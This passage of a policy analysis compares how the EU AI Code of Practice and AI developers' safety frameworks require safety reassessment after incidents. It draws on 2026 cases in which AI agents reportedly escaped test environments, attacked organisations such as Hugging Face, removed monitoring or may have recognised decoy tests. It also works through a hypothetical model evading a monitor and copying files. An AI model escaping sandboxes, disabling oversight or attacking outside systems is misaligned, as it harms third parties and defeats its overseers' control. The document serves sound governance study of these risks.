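| Update the Model Report after an event | "A reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds |
| Update it for a deliberate change to the model | Before the changed model goes on the market |
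| Update it for the developer's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Send the update to the AI Office | Five business days after internal approval |

The strictest rule applies to changes the developer chooses to make, because the developer can delay them. The Code sets no fixed deadline for reassessing safety after unexpected events. For example, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days but can take an unspecified "reasonable" time to work out whether the model is still safe enough to sell.

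If the AI Office agrees, a signatory can send a Model Report or an update up to 15 business days late. It must then provide an interim report without delay, including the justification and the conditions under which that justification would fail.

Customers can usually keep using the model during the reassessment. If a signatory finds the risks unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that it soon will, Measure 4.2 requires it to take appropriate measures, which may include restricting or withdrawing the model. But Measure 7.6 doesn't require any restriction while the signatory is still reassessing the risks. An American nuclear contractor that declared a similar doubt would first have to put its facility in a safe condition.

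### Reviewing the whole framework

Each signatory also has a Framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits risk across all its models. Measure 1.3 separately requires the company to review its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it.

The same distinction applies to a lift owner. A slipping brake is a reason to re-examine the safety case for that lift, while if the maintenance firm has been skipping brake tests in every building, the owner has to re-examine its rules for supervising the firm.

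Near misses and events involving similar models can also reopen the Framework, but only if they are "likely to indicate" that the risks from at least one of the company's models are unacceptable. A near miss could reopen a Model Report without reopening the Framework. A company whose staff ignored an alarm might need to reopen both, because the Framework review covers every instance in which staff departed from the Framework and their reasons. The review must also cover how the company expects to develop and sell its models over the next 12 months.

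### Should only major shifts in risk require an update?

One objection to these duties is that only major shifts in risk should require updates. Developers change their models often, by training them further or connecting them to new tools, and every report takes time from people who could be testing safeguards. Companies have already sent American drug regulators far more reports than anyone needs.

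The Code partly addresses this objection. Only material changes count, and a recital on proportionality confirms that signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Smaller companies can provide less detail.

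In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting mention "difficult trade-offs" but don't discuss how often developers should update their reports. They say they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, which limits the total burden. They also warn that hundreds of models may soon exceed the computing threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, the objection about burden will become stronger.

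A more basic problem with a trigger based on major shifts in risk would be that the developer often can't tell whether the risk has shifted until it has reassessed it. A developer that had just learned its model recognises tests could truthfully report it knew of no major shift. The objection is more persuasive against the six-monthly update, which can require a full assessment when nothing has cast doubt on the justification.

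### Who has signed and what they publish

The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As of January 2026, Meta was the most notable company to refuse. Meta still has to comply with the Act but can do so another way.

It is unclear whether any signatory has published the conditions under which its justification would fail. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A summary of a Model Report must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but it can leave out these conditions. OpenAI's public document summarises its Framework, but the conditions belong in each model's Model Report.

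Secrecy is partly justified, because attackers could use a published condition such as "the monitor misses more than 70 requests in 1,000" to estimate roughly how often the monitor fails. But secrecy also means that an outside researcher may find that a condition has occurred without knowing it was on the list. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds limited visibility into how developers escalate and respond to new evidence of biological risk, both before and after release.

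The AI Office sees the unredacted reports, except for anything that national security laws require a signatory to remove, but it has to work with standards that the developers largely wrote themselves. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. The wording of a condition is one of these choices, because a developer can fill in the required section of the report with only vague conditions.

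### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

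The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risks. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An engineer who believes an employer has ignored a listed condition can now report it through these channels.

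By 9 October the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The two companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews article that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The Commission asked how many incidents there were and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The second question comes close to asking whether the companies reopened their safety arguments.

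On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act exempts research, and legal experts disagree about whether this exemption covers attacks during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Either way, the exemption shouldn't determine whether a Model Report needs updating, because Measure 7.6 makes no exception for incidents during tests, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was already on sale.

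## AI developers' frameworks: what their trigger wording requires

The largest AI developers have written their own rules, usually called safety frameworks, for deciding whether a model is safe enough to build and release. A company can change its framework without a regulator's approval. Its obligations after an incident often depend on a single verb in the framework. For example, wording that says the company "may" update a safety case does not require it to do so.

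### Most triggers concern new abilities

Developers designed these frameworks mainly to catch models that had become more capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timetables for testing models among the policies' shared features.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) follows this pattern. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It will also publish a separate analysis of one model if:

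- it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public; or
- it determines that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those models, through sabotage or by automating research. It then has 30 days.

An incident meets neither condition by itself. Suppose an Anthropic model that customers have used for months gets past a monitor and copies a company's files. The model is no more capable than it was the day before, so Anthropic can wait to address the incident until its next Risk Report, which will discuss how well its safeguards work and any noteworthy departures from those described in the previous report.

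Anthropic might not discuss the incident in a Risk Report until nearly seven months after it happened. A report has to be complete only up to a date that may be 30 days before publication. If the incident happened just after that date, Anthropic could leave it out of the report due in a month and discuss it in the next one. Anthropic can act sooner, and in Europe the code of practice may require it to.

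Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) comes closer to testing whether a claim still holds. When Google changes a model it has already released, it repeats the full assessment if the new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if Google also believes that this "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. The wording resembles that of Measure 7.6 of the EU code. But the test applies only to changes in the model, so the discovery that an old evaluation was faulty would not meet it.

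Google also sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that may soon reach a dangerous level of ability. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google will assess how close the model is to the dangerous level and prepare a response. If Google concludes that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This makes sense if the threshold was too low, but a company under pressure to release a model could also do it to avoid an inconvenient warning. An outsider would need to see the company's reasoning to tell the difference.

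### What each company promises after an incident

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the rule closest to a claim-based trigger. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. This rule does not require anyone to have been harmed. The framework also lists the kinds of claim that such evidence could undermine. For example, OpenAI may argue that a misaligned model can't do harm because its permissions and environment give it no way to act. An agent that reaches the internet from a closed test environment is evidence against that claim.

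OpenAI's rule covers safeguards rather than abilities and has no deadline. If someone publishes a better way to draw out a model's abilities, OpenAI promises only to reassess its evaluations "as needed".

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the firmest wording about incidents. Meta will update its published report on a model "promptly" when a change in circumstances "materially alters our previous risk assessment". Meta's examples of such a change include a model's involvement in a major incident, though the rule does not define "major". The wording is also somewhat circular, because Meta can't know whether a change alters its assessment until it has reassessed the model.

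Google's wording is weaker. After release, its safety cases "may be updated" as a result of monitoring, including information about incidents. Material updates "will be submitted" to a governance body for review, so review is required only if Google chooses to update the safety case. Google is firmer about the framework as a whole, which it will review every year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it.

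| Company | Event | Response | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A noteworthy change in its safeguards, or a departure from them | "Will" discuss it in a Risk Report | The next report, three to six months after the last | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google | Information from monitoring, including incidents | "May" update the safety case | None | "The appropriate governance function" |
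| OpenAI | Reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected | "Will" check it and review the safeguards | None | An internal safety group advises and the company's leaders decide |
| Meta | A change that materially alters the risk assessment | "Will" update its report | "Promptly" | The Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer |

In the example of the copied files, OpenAI's wording would clearly require a review, because the monitor did not work as expected. Meta's would require an update if the company considered the incident major. Google's would permit one. None of these four rules requires the company to restrict the model in the meantime.

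None of the developers' frameworks uses the phrase "material new information". Anthropic uses "noteworthy new information", but only for looking back at earlier decisions to use a model internally. OpenAI reviews its list of tracked risks when it learns "significant new information". Google's and Meta's rules use "material" or "materially" without specifying whose decision the information has to matter to.

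### When a rival's model lowers the standard

A rival's behaviour can also lead a developer to accept weaker safeguards. OpenAI could reduce its requirements if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google may consider other companies' less protected models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on this kind of comparison needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

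The reasoning is that withholding a model does little good if the public can already use an equally dangerous one. But this argument, like any comparison, needs a trigger tied to the rival, because the rival may later withdraw its model or add safeguards. Under a related rule, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a rival's much better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model for this.

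### Why Anthropic gave up fixed numbers

Anthropic's policy used to contain triggers that anyone with the figures could apply. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, the company had to repeat its comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements from further training and better tools. The 2023 version allowed only three months.

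A trigger based on a multiple of computing power has an advantage over one based on a calendar date, because it comes sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the same fourfold increase would take less than four months. However, an incident or the discovery that a test was faulty would not set off either kind of trigger.

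Anthropic loosened these rules after breaking them. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy's history page that it reviewed its own conduct in 2024 and found it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason in writing before answering. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to show a required safety buffer, under which a model had to be safe even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

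Anthropic gave two main reasons for the changes. The first was that the three-month limit had pushed staff to test often instead of well, and a three-day delay had improved the results. The second was that the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to say how large the safety buffer should be. Version 2.0 therefore dropped the sixfold buffer and replaced a set of tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that the model was still far from a dangerous level of ability.

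The complete rewrite of February 2026 went further, and the present policy contains neither the fourfold increase nor the six months of improvements. Anthropic now considers lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. It also worries that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That worry is a reason to promise less about when to pause, but it does not explain why a company should re-examine its safety arguments less often.

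Meta still uses computing power as a trigger but sets no numerical threshold. It publishes a new report, "as appropriate", when a model update involves "a substantial increase in computing resources". Two engineers could disagree about whether a threefold increase was substantial, whereas under Anthropic's old rule they could have just looked up the figure.

### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

The best test of these frameworks so far came when OpenAI had to deal with the Hugging Face incident and a much more capable model within a few weeks. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

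Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most capable models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and software rewards good results. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role in the attack.

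On 7 August, the night before it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability for Astra. In that document, it paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August, it had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and decided to revise the Preparedness Framework.

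The table compares these steps with the version of the framework from April 2025.

| Step | Closest written rule | Did the rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing risky research runs and two weeks of training | Review the safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are not working | No, it requires a review and not a pause |
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Add safeguards during development if a model has reached Critical or the company forecasts that it will | Largely yes |
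| Holding back the largest training run | The same rule | Only if OpenAI forecast that the run would produce a Critical model |
| Revising the framework | OpenAI "expects" to update it before any model reaches Critical | No, an expectation is not a promise |

OpenAI therefore did more after the incident than its rule on failing safeguards required. A different rule in the framework may have applied earlier. It requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of any model with "High" cyber ability, a level GPT-5.6 Sol had reached. It is debatable whether a test with tens of thousands of agents counts as a deployment, but if it does, OpenAI should have had those safeguards in place before the attack.

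OpenAI's framework had already described this danger in its entry on High cyber ability, where a model able to get past a sandbox or a monitoring service could weaken the company's control over every other risk. Yet nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI was in effect relying on an unwritten inability argument, so no trigger could be attached to it.

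### Did OpenAI have to halt Astra completely?

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. The guideline for Critical cyber ability is stricter and calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI instead continued the work on Astra that met its new requirements.

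In its document for regulators, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The company's usual practice therefore fits badly with the defence that the guideline applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and that on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule this out.

A better defence is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, meaning decided what they should be, and it could have done that on the same day. The 7 August announcement lists stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, but doesn't identify them as the Critical standard. A separate rule still requires the safeguards to reduce the risk enough during development. OpenAI may well have complied with both rules, but readers can't confirm this from what it has published.

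In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But it announced the revision 11 days after it could no longer rule out that level, and it was still using the 2025 definition when it confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical.

It is also hard to tell which event triggered which step. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI told reporters its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. If the two-week pause began when OpenAI discovered the breach on 20 July, it ended on about 3 August, before the finding about Astra, so the breach alone must have caused it. The cause matters because a company that pauses only when a new model is also alarming might not pause after a similar breach by an ordinary model.

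### What OpenAI did before resuming

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after its new security requirements were in place. During the pause, it had done smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Some smaller experiments remained on hold.

OpenAI also turned the incident into a test. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks the agents had been working on, and added decoy systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

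The decoy result is useful evidence about one kind of behaviour, but it does not show that Astra would never attack a real system, since a model might avoid decoys because it recognised them. In October, OpenAI discovered that an Astra agent had removed monitoring. That agent was not on a hacking task, so the case does not contradict the decoy result. But it is reasonable evidence that a safeguard was not working as expected, so OpenAI's own rule required a review.

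OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a safety case for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The guidelines include a section on investigating misalignment incidents, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalise such practices.

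The company has also tried to get news of incidents to the right people, which did not happen before it resumed testing in July. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a new process for staff to raise safety problems internally.

### Breaches at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic discovered the breaches by its own models after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Axios reports. The incident thus led Anthropic to learn what had happened in its own tests, even though its policy does not require a review after another developer's incident.

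The versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks compared here took effect before these disclosures, but they can still show what the companies had promised. Anthropic's discovery would start its 30-day limit only if the company determined that a model it was using internally posed significantly greater risks than those it had already analysed. Anthropic could reasonably decide that a breach during a hacking test revealed a weakness in the test environment rather than a more dangerous model. The breach would then belong in the next Risk Report, as a case in which the safeguards had not worked as described.

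Meta promises to update a report after a major incident, but models it has not yet released may not have a report to update. Another of Meta's rules partly fills this gap by requiring the report that accompanies a release to include evidence of risks from earlier deployments, including use inside the company. A breach in testing could therefore appear in that report, but possibly not until months after it happened.

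### When a company judges its own threshold

People can disagree about whether a model has crossed even a carefully defined threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. The company had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain trigger, because the company did the work without first having to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

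Anthropic has since revised its definition of that threshold twice. The February version described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean twice as much progress in AI or twice as much work from each researcher, and in April Anthropic chose the first meaning. In July it clarified that AI's contribution counts only if the overall pace of progress increases. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year, and human research then slows so much that growth would fall to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, because two years of threefold growth now happen in one (3 × 3 = 9). Under the July wording, this does not cross the threshold by this route, because the overall pace is still ninefold.

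Anthropic chose this wording because it wants the threshold to mark the start of a runaway acceleration, and steady progress does not show one. But a company with different wording would have to treat the same facts as a dangerous development. Publishing each change with an explanation at least lets outsiders see that the rule has changed and argue about whether it should have.

### The case for flexible wording

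Nobody can list every event in advance. According to Constantin, Pachocki concluded from the breach that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". The trigger wording "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working" covers even the agents' message board, which a list of events would probably have left out.

Specific rules can also go out of date. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that tests chosen beforehand could miss new risks or raise unnecessary alarms. Google argues that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. If a policy names a test that models have since learned to recognise, a developer could follow the policy exactly and learn nothing from the test.

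### The case against it

Flexible wording leaves the decision to people who may lose money by reopening a safety argument. OpenAI reports that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays", and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can conflict with a company's immediate competitive and commercial priorities.

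AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety practices, made a similar criticism when OpenAI revised its framework in 2025. Its review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for the risk of misalignment. OpenAI generally did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the reviewer concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The events of 2026 support part of this criticism, since it is still unclear whether the framework required OpenAI to have safeguards in place for its hacking tests.

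The arguments for flexibility are much stronger for the description of the event than for the rest of the rule. A developer may not be able to predict how its safeguards will fail, but it can still specify who must investigate a failure and within how many days. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts already combines a broad trigger, "a likely violation of a critical security boundary", with a fixed deadline. The Preparedness Framework's safeguards review has an equally broad trigger but no time limit.

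A time limit also makes it possible to notice when a company has broken its promise. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because its policy set a specific time limit, which the word "promptly" would not have done. Staff may rush to meet a deadline, as Anthropic's did, but a company can reduce this risk by setting a short limit for deciding whether to reopen the argument and a longer one for finishing the work.

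### Outside checks on the company's judgement

Developers have begun to let outsiders check some of these judgements. Anthropic commissions an annual third-party review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could find that a Risk Report was late, but does not assess whether the company was right to call an incident minor. Outside experts must review the substance of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic notes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

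OpenAI began a pilot of "embedded assessments" in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include secure on-site access, a process for resolving disputes and rules on when the assessors may publish. People working inside the company are more likely to see trouble early than reviewers who read a finished report. But under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders still make the final decision about safeguards, so an assessor who found that a claim had failed could press them to reopen the safety argument but could not reopen it alone.
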